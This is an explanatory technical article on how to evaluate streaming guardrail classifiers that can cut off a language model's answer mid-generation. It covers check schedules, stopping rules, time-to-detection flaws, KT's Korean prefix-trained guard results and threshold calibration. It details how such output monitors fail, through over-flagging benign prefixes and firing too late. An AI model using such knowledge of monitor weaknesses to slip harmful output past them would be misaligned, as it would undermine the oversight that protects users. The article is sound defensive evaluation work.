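# Evaluating streaming guardrail classifiers: prefix protocols, stopping rules and time to detection

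## What a streaming guardrail decides and how its errors are counted

A streaming guardrail classifier checks a language model's answer while the model is still producing it, and can end the answer partway. It is one kind of guardrail classifier, or guard, whose only task is to label text as safe or unsafe under some policy. A guard is separate from the training that teaches a language model to refuse bad requests. In the deployed system described in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a model that declines by itself returns ordinary text, while an answer cut off by a streaming classifier ends with the stop reason "refusal" after whatever text had already arrived.

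Testing a guard on finished answers is an ordinary classification problem. Testing it on unfinished answers is harder because the guard has to decide before the answer is complete, while the label usually describes the whole answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on production defences against attempts to trick a model into harmful output, treats this mismatch as a core difficulty of streaming classification.

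### Where the check sits

Products stream answers because language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and long answers take a while. OpenAI's developer guide presents streaming as a way to show the beginning of an answer while the model generates the rest, but warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

The simplest way to moderate an answer is to classify it once it is complete. Most open guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, work this way. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) calls this method fundamentally incompatible with streaming, because the user may have read the text by the time the verdict arrives. This method is still adequate for auditing stored conversations. When a developer requests moderation scores along with an answer from OpenAI's API, the scores also arrive only after the full output exists.

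A product can avoid the exposure by holding the text back. OpenAI's moderation guide tells developers to review the scores before showing the output, which protects the user but gives up the speed of streaming. As a compromise, Amazon Bedrock's default, synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before releasing them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

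The remaining option is to check the unfinished answer while the user reads it. Bedrock's asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately, scans in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation for a separate guardrails library, describes a similar mode in which violating text may briefly appear.

Chunk-by-chunk holding and background checking both require the guard to judge unfinished text, but they differ in what the user has already seen when the guard decides. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) therefore gives an output guard two duties, to decide whether text violates the policy and to intervene before the violating text reaches the user. Scoring only the guard's decisions does not test whether it intervenes in time.

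NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* shows how settings in the NeMo Guardrails toolkit affect what the user sees and what the guard checks. By default, the toolkit collects 200 tokens, passes them to the user, and then runs the check. One setting makes the check run first, so the user never sees a blocked chunk. The toolkit also carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk for continuity, so from the second chunk on, the guard receives 250 tokens and nothing earlier. For long answers, a test that gives the guard all the text from the first token onwards therefore doesn't match this deployment.

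### Two kinds of guard

Some streaming guards are separate models that read the text. The Qwen Team released its guard in two versions. One writes a verdict on a finished response, and the other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has an added classification layer that labels every token as it arrives. HaloGuard 2.0 is a small guard that also works token by token. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) found that it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when one graphics processor moderates 64 answers at a time.

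Other guards are small classifiers attached to the generating model. They use its internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token, which already encode much about the content. The linear probes of *Constitutional Classifiers++* take a weighted sum of the activations at each token and convert it into a probability of harm. These guards add little running time because the model has already computed the activations. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) reports an increase of 0.82 to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters.

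*Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a text-only guard, points out that a detector trained on one model's activations is tied to that model family and even to one saved version of it. A guard that reads text works with any model, including one available only through an API. Anyone can also test a text-reading guard on stored answers from any source, whereas an internal classifier needs the activations that its host model computes for the same text.

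### A response whose problem begins half-way

Suppose a film website forbids its assistant to give away endings, and a user asks whether a certain film is worth seeing. The assistant answers in four sentences of ten words each:

The film follows a retired detective who moves to Lisbon. Its photography is lovely and the score suits it. The thief turns out to be her younger brother. He hid the stolen necklace inside the old church piano.

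A *prefix* is the part of the response generated so far. The *check schedule* sets when the product runs the guard. In this example, it runs after every sentence, on prefixes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 words, and gives them unsafe scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.95.

A *stopping rule* determines when to end an answer based on its scores. The simplest is the first-flag rule, which ends the output at the first prefix whose score reaches a threshold. If p(t) is the score at check t and τ is the threshold, the rule fires at the smallest t for which p(t) ≥ τ. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes the same rule in its definition of a streaming guardrail, which returns a judgement and an action for every token and blocks the answer at the first unsafe judgement. Other rules require several high scores in a row or average over recent tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the first-flag rule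 fires after 30 words, and that point is called the *trigger*.

The *onset* is the point at which the response first becomes unsafe according to its annotation. Lenin and colleagues place it at the character where the earliest policy-breaking passage begins. In this example, the onset is the start of the third sentence, after 20 words. The detection delay, measured from onset to trigger, is therefore 10 words. The time to detection is the trigger's position as a fraction of the full length, which is 0.75 here.

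The response now has two verdicts. The *streaming verdict* is unsafe if the stopping rule fired at any point, and the *full-text verdict* is the guard's decision on all 40 words. The two verdicts agree in this case, but they can differ.

### Errors that only streaming creates

If the third sentence were "The thief turns out to be very hard to guess early" and the fourth were equally harmless, the review would be safe. A guard that runs after every sentence would probably let it pass. A guard that runs after every second word would at some point receive a prefix ending in "The thief turns out to be", where the safe review and the spoiler are nearly identical. Firing there would catch the spoiler before the brother is mentioned, but would also stop a harmless review that the guard might have passed after reading all of it.

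Lenin and colleagues say streaming adds two errors to the usual false positives and false negatives. One occurs when the guard triggers on a prefix whose response would have remained safe. Their example is an opening such as "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Wang and colleagues describe guards that block at the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing one. The same problem can occur without machine learning. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* deals with fixed word rules, and a rule that looks for the whole word "cat" matches a prefix ending in "cat" even if the next character turns it into "cats".

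Frequent checks make a guard more likely to stop a safe response, since each check can produce a false flag. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of safe prefixes at each of 20 checks, it stops between 1% and 20% of safe responses. The share would be 18% if the mistakes were independent, but successive prefixes have most of their text in common, so the true figure is probably lower. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that works sentence by sentence, counts a safe response as a streaming false positive if the guard flags any of its prefixes, and notes that this is stricter than the usual false positive rate on full responses.

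A streaming guard can interrupt many benign answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) fed answers to a guard one sentence at a time and stopped at the first score above a threshold. The guard interrupted 95.0% of the harmful answers and, at the lower threshold, which its developers chose for early interception, 28.5% of the benign ones. Training may be part of the problem. According to *From Judgment to Interference*, a paper on monitoring output as it streams, many systems apply moderators trained on complete outputs directly to incomplete ones, which lowers their performance.

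The other streaming error is stopping too late. If the guard in the spoiler example fires only at word 40, a user who sees the text immediately has already read the entire ending. Scoring by streaming verdict still counts this as a success, because the response was unsafe and the rule fired. It also counts a success if the guard fires after ten words, a detection delay of minus 10 words, when the answer has mentioned only a detective and Lisbon and nothing in it could justify a stop. This yes-or-no score per response gives triggers at words 10, 30 and 40 equal credit.

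One remedy is to report several scores separately. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does this for classification of completed responses, detection during generation, and false alarms on benign material. Most published comparisons still rely on counts of right and wrong verdicts.

### From counts to rates

With "unsafe" as the positive class, every response in a test falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe response that the guard flagged, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe response that it missed. A false positive (FP) is a safe response that the guard flagged, and a true negative (TN) is a safe response that it let through. The common measures are ratios of these counts.

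| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged responses that are unsafe |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of unsafe responses flagged |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | share of unsafe responses missed; equals 1 − recall |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe responses flagged |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
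| Balanced error rate (BER) | (FPR + FNR) / 2 | average of the two error rates |

The error formulas are the same for streaming and full-text verdicts, so readers have to check which kind of verdict a paper's "FPR" describes.

F1 can also mislead because it depends on how many unsafe responses the test set contains. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would get different F1 scores on two sets of 1,000 responses if one set contained more unsafe responses than the other.

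| | 100 unsafe, 900 safe | 500 unsafe, 500 safe |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 450 |
| False negatives | 10 | 50 |
| False positives | 45 | 25 |
| True negatives | 855 | 475 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BER | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Both columns show the same guard, but its F1 is 15 points higher on the second set because that set contains fewer safe responses for it to flag by mistake. If π is the unsafe share, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)f). The formula for the balanced error rate does not include π.

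The unsafe share varies about as much across real test sets as across the invented ones. In the six English sets that Lenin and colleagues use, it runs from 16.7% in WildGuardTest to 57.4% in BeaverTails. The guard from the table would score 0.84 at the lower share and 0.93 at the higher. A guard that flagged every response would score 0.73 on BeaverTails, higher than Llama Guard 3's 0.68 in their comparison, although no product could use such a guard.

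HaloGuard's own results show why F1 should be reported with both error rates. On XSTest-Response, a set of 446 answers to prompts that sound risky but mostly are not, the guard has an FPR of 5.4% and an FNR of 6.4%. Because 82.5% of the answers are safe, these similar rates produce about 20 false positives but only 5 misses. F1 is 0.85, but the same rates on an evenly divided set would give 0.94, which means the test's mix of safe and unsafe answers accounts for much of the lower score. On WildGuardTest the FPR is similar, at 4.9%, but F1 drops to 0.72, which reflects a real weakness because the guard misses 30.1% of the unsafe responses.

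The balanced error rate (BER) gives both kinds of error equal weight, regardless of how serious each is or how often it occurs in use. If 100 of 10,000 responses in a product were unsafe, the guard from the table would stop 90 of them along with 495 safe ones, more than five wrongful stops for every correct one, and its BER would still be 7.5%.

There is no agreed test for deciding which of these figures a developer should report. In 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared open guard models and moderation services in partnership with NVIDIA, and included several of NVIDIA's own guards. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* found no common standard for evaluating such models. Each model classified 7,232 user prompts with the assistant's answer left blank, and all calls were non-streaming, so the firm tested no partial or complete responses. The latency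 it reports is the time a guard takes to process one request, which does not indicate how far into an answer the guard would fire. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should cover conversations with several turns, images and sound, policies supplied at run time, and cost, but it does not list partial responses.

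## A protocol that checks every 100 characters: KT's Korean experiments

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already described the lack of a standard for streaming tests in *Guard Vector*. They wrote that few reports define comparable prefixes, a rule for ending the output early and shared scores, and that few check whether streaming and full-text results agree. Their own experiments at KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, include all of these.

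KT needed a guard for Korean. Meta had made Llama Guard 3 by training its general model, Llama 3.1, to classify text as safe or unsafe. Lee and colleagues subtracted Llama 3.1's weights from Llama Guard 3's and added the difference, the "guard vector", to a Llama model that already had extra training in Korean. The merged guard could classify Korean responses without further training. They then trained one copy of it on complete responses and another copy on prefixes, and compared how well the two classified unfinished text.

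### How a response gets its two verdicts

The protocol works on stored responses, in five steps:

1. Cut the response into cumulative prefixes: the first 100 characters, the first 200, and so on up to the whole text.
2. Give the guard each prefix in turn and read off the probability that it is unsafe.
3. Apply the first-flag rule with a threshold of 0.5 to get the streaming verdict.
4. Give the same guard the complete response once, with the same threshold, to get the full-text verdict.
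5. Compare both verdicts with the label of the complete response. Over the whole test set this gives an F1 and a BER for each mode, plus a TTD for streaming.

The protocol therefore checks a 250-character response at 100, 200 and 250 characters. K-intelligence's *Content Binary Guard*, the model card for the prefix-trained guard that KT released, contains code for the same loop, including the final check on the complete text.

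Lee and colleagues cut by characters because tokens differ between models. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the first 50 tokens of an answer may cover more or less text for Llama Guard 3 than for a guard from another family. Cutting after 100 characters gives every guard the same text, though the amount of content varies by language. Korean writes a whole syllable as one character, so KT's 100-character interval holds a good deal more content than 100 characters of English would.

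The guard reads only the response, not the user's question, and outputs a single token meaning safe or unsafe. The short output saves time, which matters because the guard rereads the growing response at every check. With 200 concurrent requests on the same hardware, the prefix-trained guard handled 77.5 queries per second, while Llama Guard 3, which writes several tokens per verdict, handled 51.1.

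### Labels for unfinished text

To train the prefix version, Lee and colleagues cut 10,099 Korean responses at the same 100-character points. They discarded some prefixes to balance the categories and kept 29,547, almost exactly half of them safe.

Each of these prefixes needs a label. All prefixes of a safe response are labelled safe. In an unsafe response, prefixes are labelled unsafe from the first sign of risk onwards. In the film review that gives away its ending, the opening about the detective would not be labelled unsafe, but every prefix that mentions the brother would.

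KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) gives the same number of training prefixes and the same F1 scores but a different labelling rule, under which each prefix inherits the label of the whole response. A guard trained that way would learn to label the sentence about the detective unsafe. It would be learning to predict harm from the opening, whereas under the other rule it would learn to recognise harm already in the text. KT says that several annotators had to agree on each label and that annotators rechecked items with low agreement, but this doesn't resolve the conflict between the two rules.

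The test results don't show which of these the guard learned. The protocol compares one streaming verdict per response with the label of the complete text, so a guard that fires on the detective still gets full credit.

### The two test sets

KT's own test set has 7,342 Korean responses to questions meant to draw out harmful content. Half of the responses are unsafe. The set covers eleven risk categories, from violence and weapons to "anthropomorphism", which includes an AI claiming to have emotions or consciousness. The set is not public.

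Kor Ethical QA is a public dataset of 29,146 responses. It is also half unsafe, with safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. According to the commit history of *kor_ethical_question_answer*, MrBananaHuman (2023) uploaded the data in November 2023, so the text is older than any of the guards in the comparison. The overall scores mostly reflect performance on the large categories, because 6,368 responses concern sexual content and only 24 concern fraud.

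Because both sets are evenly divided, a guard that flags every response would get an F1 of 66.7 out of 100 and a BER of 50%.

KT's training data and test set follow the same risk policy, which gives the guards KT trained an advantage over outside ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 30.4% of the unsafe responses in KT's test set even with the full text, and some of those misses may come from a different definition of unsafe. Comparing each guard's full-text and streaming results is therefore safer than ranking the guards.

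### What training on prefixes changed

The comparison also includes Kanana Safeguard, which Kakao (2025), another Korean technology company, built on its own language model and released as open source. These are the results on KT's set:

| Guard | F1, full text | F1, streaming | BER, full text | BER, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 | 85.64 | 15.23 | 12.63 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on prefixes | 96.31 | 96.51 | 3.58 | 3.42 |
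| Kanana Safeguard | 93.45 | 90.38 | 6.27 | 9.92 |
| Merged guard, no further training | 91.62 | 92.52 | 7.76 | 7.14 |
| Merged guard, trained on full texts | 98.84 | 83.61 | 1.16 | 19.57 |
| Merged guard, trained on prefixes | 98.38 | 98.36 | 1.61 | 1.63 |

The guard trained on full texts had the best F1 of the six on complete responses and the worst in streaming. Nearly all of its streaming errors were false positives. Of the 3,671 safe responses in the set, it wrongly flagged about 34 when it read them whole and about 1,430 in streaming. It missed only 7 unsafe responses in streaming.

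The prefix-trained guard's F1 was nearly the same in streaming as on full text. In streaming it flagged about 12 more safe responses and about 10 more unsafe ones, and these changes nearly cancel out in the F1. Llama Guard 3's score was also stable after the same training, so the stability seems to come from training on prefixes rather than from the merging.

The same pattern was stronger on Kor Ethical QA. The prefix-trained guard's score barely changed, from 97.75 to 97.79, while the full-text-trained guard's score fell from 98.19 to 71.54, not far above the 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging everything. The full-text-trained guard stopped 79.5% of the safe responses.

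Word order may partly explain why a guard that judges complete Korean answers so well flags so many safe beginnings. In Korean, the verb comes at the end of the sentence, usually with the negation. A refusal such as "I cannot explain how to make a bomb" therefore tends to mention the bomb first and "cannot" last, so a prefix that stops in the middle includes the bomb but not the refusal. Lee and colleagues also note that models sometimes quote a sensitive question before answering it harmlessly. A guard trained only on finished answers has no training in judging such fragments. If word order is a major cause, the drop might be smaller in English.

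Full-text training can still serve as a first step. *SentGuard* trains its guard to judge complete conversations, then trains it on sentence-by-sentence prefixes like those it receives in use.

K-intelligence's model card adds a result for ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard that the paper tests only on full texts. Its F1 on KT's set fell from 63.79 on full texts to 52.61 in streaming. This drop is weak evidence about streaming, because the two runs must have differed in something besides the prefixes, perhaps the prompt or a missing final check. When half the responses are unsafe, recall equals F1 × BER / (1 − F1), with both scores as fractions. This gives a recall of about 47% on full texts and 36% in streaming. With a final check on the complete response, streaming recall cannot be lower than full-text recall, because that check flags everything the guard would flag in the full text.

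### Checking twice as often

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a check every 50 characters. This schedule keeps all the old checks and adds new ones between them, as well as an earlier first check, at which the guard has only 50 characters to go on. The share of safe responses that each guard stopped on KT's set rose, in some cases steeply:

| Guard | FPR, full text | FPR, every 100 characters | FPR, every 50 characters |
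|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.08% | 0.54% | 5.20% |
| Kanana Safeguard | 1.88% | 12.94% | 23.97% |
| Merged guard, no further training | 0.41% | 2.56% | 10.84% |
| Merged guard, trained on full texts | 0.93% | 38.95% | 75.65% |
| Merged guard, trained on prefixes | 0.82% | 1.14% | 1.50% |

The same Llama Guard 3 model stopped almost ten times as many safe responses when it checked every 50 characters as when it checked every 100. A streaming false positive rate therefore means little without its check schedule. The increase could come from the larger number of checks or from the shorter first prefix, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A run that checked every 50 characters but started at 100 would have separated them.

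The full-text-trained guard's F1 fell to 72.56 on KT's set and 67.41 on Kor Ethical QA, where it now stopped 96.7% of the safe responses. The prefix-trained guard still scored 98.32 and 97.66. K-intelligence advises developers to keep the interval close to the one used in training. The repeated test suggests that the prefix-trained guard tolerates at least a halving of that interval, since half of the new cut points fell at lengths absent from its training prefixes, such as 50 and 150 characters.

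The repeat is slightly inconsistent with the main experiment. The paper gives a gain of 0.15 points for the prefix-trained guard on KT's set, from a full-text F1 of 98.17 to 98.32, but the same guard's full-text F1 in the main experiment is 98.38. The 98.17 matches a result from another experiment, in which Lee and colleagues tried system prompts (the standing instructions to the guard) of different lengths. The guard scored 98.17 with the longest prompt, which describes all eleven risk categories, and 98.38 with a single line of instruction, which they adopted.

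The gain of 0.15 becomes a loss of 0.06 when measured against the adopted prompt's score. Both differences are tiny and don't change the conclusion about prefix training. The false positive rates are harder to interpret. On complete responses, the guard wrongly flags 0.82% with the short prompt and 1.47% with the long one. The 50-character run's rate of 1.50% is practically no increase if that run also used the long prompt, but nearly double if it used the short one.

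### The all-safe test

Lee and colleagues also tested the guards on harmless answers that contain alarming words, such as answers on how to gut a fish or make a festival crowd "burn with excitement". Of the 1,012 items they collected, they used 904 for training and 108 for testing. All 108 are safe, so accuracy is the share that the guard lets through.

| Guard | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, streaming |
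|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Kanana Safeguard | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| Merged guard, no further training | 95.4% | 88.9% |
| Merged guard, trained on full texts | 90.7% | 26.9% |
| Merged guard, trained on prefixes | 99.1% | 98.1% |

With 108 responses, each one accounts for almost one percentage point. The prefix-trained guard let through 107 in full text and 106 in streaming. The full-text-trained guard let through 98 in full text but only 29 in streaming, a drop far too large for the sample size to explain.

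Training on prefixes may not fully explain the gap between the two guards. Lee and colleagues label the prefix-trained guard in this experiment as trained with over-refusal examples, and the full-text-trained guard as trained without them. These 904 examples include harmless answers that contain alarming words, as well as needless refusals. If the labels are right, the guards differ in two respects, and the prefix-trained one was trained on items from the same collection as the test. But Lee and colleagues write in an appendix that all the trained guards received both kinds of data, and they don't reconcile the two descriptions.

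Elsewhere in the table, the merged guard with no further training lost only 7 responses in streaming, from 103 to 96, although it had seen neither prefixes nor over-refusal examples from KT. Lacking the examples therefore isn't enough to cause a collapse. Something about the full-text training made the guard worse on prefixes than before. It is still unknown how much of the damage the over-refusal examples would have prevented. This uncertainty also affects the main results if they come from the same pair of guards. Testing a full-text-trained guard that had certainly seen the examples would settle the question.

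The prefix version was probably also trained on more examples, because the 10,099 complete responses yielded nearly three times as many prefixes. The balance of labels is a less likely explanation, because about 62% of the complete responses were safe, compared with half of the prefixes. If anything, that difference should have made the full-text version slower to flag.

### How early is early?

Lee and colleagues measure speed by time to detection (TTD), the point at which the guard triggers as a percentage of the response's full length. They average it over the unsafe responses that the guard catches. The guards' average TTD ranged from 40.8 to 53.4% on KT's set and from 48.8 to 62.7% on Kor Ethical QA. They take this as a sign that guards can block early enough to be useful.

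No guard can fire before the first check, so the check schedule sets a minimum TTD. In an unsafe answer of 200 characters, with checks at 100 and 200, TTD can only be 50% or 100%, however quick the guard is. In an answer of 2,000 characters, the first check comes at 5%. The responses in these tests are short, averaging about 2.5 prefixes in KT's set and about 1.7 in Kor Ethical QA, so the minimum is high.

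The published counts allow an estimate of this floor for Kor Ethical QA. The set yields 49,692 prefixes. Each of its 14,573 safe responses must account for at least one, which leaves at most 35,119 for the unsafe responses, or 2.41 each. If a response has n checks, the first comes no earlier than 1/n of the way through, so on average the first check on an unsafe response comes at 41.5% or later. (The paper also counts unsafe prefixes separately, but only 22,140 of them. If these were all the checks on unsafe responses, the floor would be 65.8%, above every TTD in the paper, so the count evidently leaves some checks out.)

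The guard trained on full text gives an upper limit for the floor. It flagged 99.97% of the unsafe responses, at an average of 48.8% of their length, and it can't have flagged any before the first check. The floor is therefore between about 41.5% and 48.8%.

Most of the prefix-trained guard's 56.6% TTD on Kor Ethical QA is therefore the wait for the first check, so the figure does not mean that the guard needed more than half of the answer to reach a decision. The guard with the best TTD, 48.8%, also stopped 79.5% of the safe responses. Its TTD was low because it flagged almost everything at the first check or soon after. A rule that stopped every response after 100 characters, regardless of content, would match the floor exactly.

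On KT's set, the same calculation puts the first check at 25% or later. That bound is too loose to show how much of the TTD comes from waiting for the first check. The repeat with checks every 50 characters could have helped, because an earlier first check lowers the minimum possible TTD, but Lee and colleagues report only F1 and the error rates for it.

TTD also doesn't account for where the harmful content begins. If an answer is harmless for its first 60%, a guard that fires at 50% gets a better TTD than one that fires at 65%, even though it fired before any harmful content appeared. And because TTD is a percentage, it depends on how much text follows the trigger. A guard that always needs 100 characters would score 50% on a 200-character answer and 5% on a 2,000-character one.

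The average TTD excludes missed responses, including the 22.5% of unsafe responses in Kor Ethical QA that Llama Guard 3 missed in streaming. A guard that catches only responses that are blatantly harmful from the first line can therefore have a lower TTD than one that also catches responses that turn harmful late, unless the measure penalizes each miss.

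## Do streaming and full-text verdicts agree?

A guard's F1 can stay level between full-text and streaming evaluation while many of its verdicts change. Under the first-flag rule, streaming can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one but never the reverse. Lee and colleagues conclude that their prefix-trained guard performs as well on streams as on finished texts, because its F1 barely changes between the two, but this doesn't show that the verdicts are the same.

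### Why streaming can only add flags

Suppose a guard checks a response n times, and the last check covers the finished text. The full-text verdict is unsafe if the last score, p(n), reaches the threshold τ. The streaming verdict is unsafe if any score from p(1) to p(n) reaches τ. Those scores include p(n), so if the guard flags a response in full, it also flags it in streaming.

The extra flags on safe responses are false positives, so the FPR cannot fall. Those on unsafe responses are true positives, so the FNR cannot rise. This holds however accurate the guard is.

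Adding checks to a schedule has the same effect if the new schedule keeps all the old checks, as KT's 50-character schedule does. Changing from a check every 100 characters to one every 70 may not have the same effect, because it removes most of the old cut points.

KT's published error rates all follow this pattern. There are 24 of them, an FPR and an FNR for each of six guards on two test sets. Every FPR rose and every FNR fell when the guards went from checking the full text to checking every 100 characters, and again when the interval dropped to 50 characters.

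The argument fails if the last check covers anything other than the finished text, or if the threshold, the instructions to the guard or the stopping rule differ between the two runs. NVIDIA's toolkit, for example, gives the guard at most 250 tokens at a time. A guard might flag a long answer because of a connection between its beginning and end, but no single 250-token window would contain both.

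Agreement also depends on how the full-text verdict is defined. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) follows the published rule for the token-level guard SingProbe, which flags a response if any token reaches a probability of 0.5. The streaming and full-text verdicts then agree automatically, because both flag a response if a single token reaches the threshold.

When the conditions hold, the verdict changes only if the guard flags part of a response but would clear the full text, as with the harmless film review cut off at "The thief turns out to be". This is odder when the response is unsafe, because the early flag was correct. A long harmless ending may outweigh one unsafe sentence, or the early flag may have been correct by chance.

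### How small error rates add up

A guard that checks every token may run hundreds of checks on one answer. If it wrongly flags one safe prefix in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a safe answer of 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To keep that chance to 5%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one safe prefix in 10,000.

Successive prefixes overlap, so real errors tend to repeat. A guard that wrongly flags a sentence about poisonous mushrooms will probably still flag it ten tokens later. The later flags do no further damage, because the first already ends the output. Errors also cluster in answers on sensitive subjects, while a guard may never come close to flagging a soup recipe.

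However, tests on overlapping text can still produce different errors. *ByteMark* (2026) describes a detector for watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in generated text. The detector tests the same text with six settings, and its false positives added up almost as fast as if the six tests had been independent.

The calculation also assumes the same error rate at every check, which can be badly wrong. KT's responses get about 2.5 checks each. The guard trained on full texts wrongly flags 0.93% of safe responses when given the full text, so at that rate per check its streaming FPR would be at most 2 to 3%. It was 38.95%, because the guard is much less accurate on the beginnings of responses. The prefix-trained guard wrongly flags 0.82% of safe full texts, which would allow a streaming FPR of up to about 2%, but the measured rate was 1.14%. A developer therefore can't estimate a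 streaming FPR by multiplying the full-text rate by the number of checks, and has to run the streaming test.

### Counting changed verdicts

Under the first-flag rule, verdicts can change in only one direction, so KT's published rates are enough to calculate how many changed. A one-point fall in the FNR means that the guard caught an extra 1% of the unsafe responses. Without this rule, the same fall could be the net result of many changes in both directions.

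On KT's set, Llama Guard 3's FNR fell from 30.37% on full text to 24.71% in streaming, so it caught about 208 more of the 3,671 unsafe responses. Its FPR rose from 0.08% to 0.54%, or about 17 more false flags. In total, about 225 of the 7,342 verdicts changed, and F1 rose by 3.59 points. For the prefix-trained guard, about 22 verdicts changed.

| Guard and test set | Correct flags added | False flags added | F1, full text | F1, streaming |
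|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, KT's set | 208 | 17 | 82.05 | 85.64 |
| Merged guard, trained on full texts, KT's set | 44 | 1,396 | 98.84 | 83.61 |
| Merged guard, trained on prefixes, KT's set | 10 | 12 | 98.38 | 98.36 |
| Merged guard, trained on prefixes, Kor Ethical QA | 68 | 60 | 97.75 | 97.79 |
| Merged guard, no further training, Kor Ethical QA | 551 | 634 | 94.80 | 94.72 |

The last two rows show that F1 can stay almost the same when many verdicts change. The two scores moved by only 0.04 and 0.08 points, which would count as parity in both cases. But the guard with no further training changed about 1,185 verdicts, nine times as many as the prefix-trained guard did on the same responses. BER reflects this change only slightly more than F1 does, rising from 4.96% to 5.25%.

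The cancellation follows from the formula for F1. If *U* is the number of unsafe responses, F1 equals 2TP / (TP + FP + *U*). Adding *a* correct flags and *b* false ones changes it to 2(TP + *a*) / (TP + *a* + FP + *b* + *U*), which is higher than before if *a* / (*a* + *b*) is greater than half the old F1. A guard with an F1 of 0.948 therefore keeps the same score when 47.4% of its added flags are correct. For the guard in the last row, the share was 46.5%, so F1 hardly changed. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, BER stays the same when 50% of the added flags are correct.

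A better report would count the changes separately for safe and unsafe responses, and in both directions. No verdict should change from unsafe to safe, so counting these changes is a useful test of the code. A few may still occur because of rounding, since a model's outputs can differ slightly when a graphics processor groups its calculations differently. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran their guard in two ways on the same text, 0.16 to 0.26% of its verdicts on individual tokens changed. Hundreds of changes from unsafe to safe would mean that the two runs differed in more than rounding.

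McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, can then show whether streaming made the guard more or less accurate on the test set. It uses only the responses on which the two modes disagree. If a is the number of errors that streaming corrected and b is the number it introduced, the statistic is (a − b)² / (a + b). When the two kinds of change are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

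Llama Guard 3's counts on KT's set give a test statistic of 162, so its gain in accuracy there is not due to chance. The guard in the last row gets 5.8, so its tiny fall in F1 reflects a small but real loss of accuracy. The prefix-trained guard gets 0.2 on KT's set and 0.5 on Kor Ethical QA, so neither result shows a gain or a loss. A low value doesn't prove that the verdicts agree, because a guard that corrected 1,000 errors and introduced 1,000 others would score zero. Reports should therefore give the counts before the test result.

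Like F1, the result of McNemar's test depends on the share of unsafe responses. If only 100 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, then at Llama Guard 3's rates, streaming would catch about 6 more unsafe responses than full-text classification but falsely flag about 46 more safe ones. F1 would fall from about 0.78 to 0.66 instead of rising. These figures are rough because the full-text FPR comes from only three false flags, but they show that the same change in verdicts can look like an improvement on a balanced test set and a loss in deployment.

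### Comparing guards at the same false positive rate

Streaming raises both recall and the FPR, so comparing two guards at their default settings doesn't separate their ability to recognise harm from their tendency to flag. On KT's set, Kanana Safeguard caught 93.1% of the unsafe responses in streaming and stopped 12.9% of the safe ones. The merged guard with no further training caught 88.3% and stopped 2.6%. We can't tell from these figures whether Kanana is better at recognising harm or simply flags more.

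The comparison is fair if both guards stop the same share of safe responses. To do this, a developer runs each guard on a separate set of safe responses, records the highest score each response reaches at any check, and picks the threshold that only, say, 5% of those scores reach. A threshold chosen from scores on finished texts would be too low, because earlier checks add more flags.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give this procedure a statistical guarantee. They define a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe output, and choose a single threshold for all steps. If k of n safe calibration responses raise an alarm, their simpler method requires (k + 1) / (n + 1) to be no higher than the target false alarm rate. With 99 safe responses and a target of 5%, it allows four false alarms. The false alarm rate then stays within the target on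 average over possible calibration sets, provided that the responses in use come from the same distribution as the calibration responses. A stricter method meets the target with a chosen level of confidence, but sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

In tests on harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the target, but the share of unsafe conversations caught depended on which guard the threshold was applied to. Llama Guard, checking after each turn of conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour, caught less than 80% of the unsafe ones. A good threshold can control how often a weak guard interrupts, but it can't improve the guard's ability to recognise unsafe conversations.

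Some guards write a verdict in words and have no threshold to adjust. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) calculates a score for these guards from the probabilities they give to the possible verdict words. It compares moderation models at the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items. When a model's default setting flags more than that, its detection rate at the 5% limit can be far lower than its default results suggest. The main comparison uses the same items to set a model's threshold and to test it, which can inflate its results, so the developers also repeated the comparison with separate items for setting thresholds and testing.

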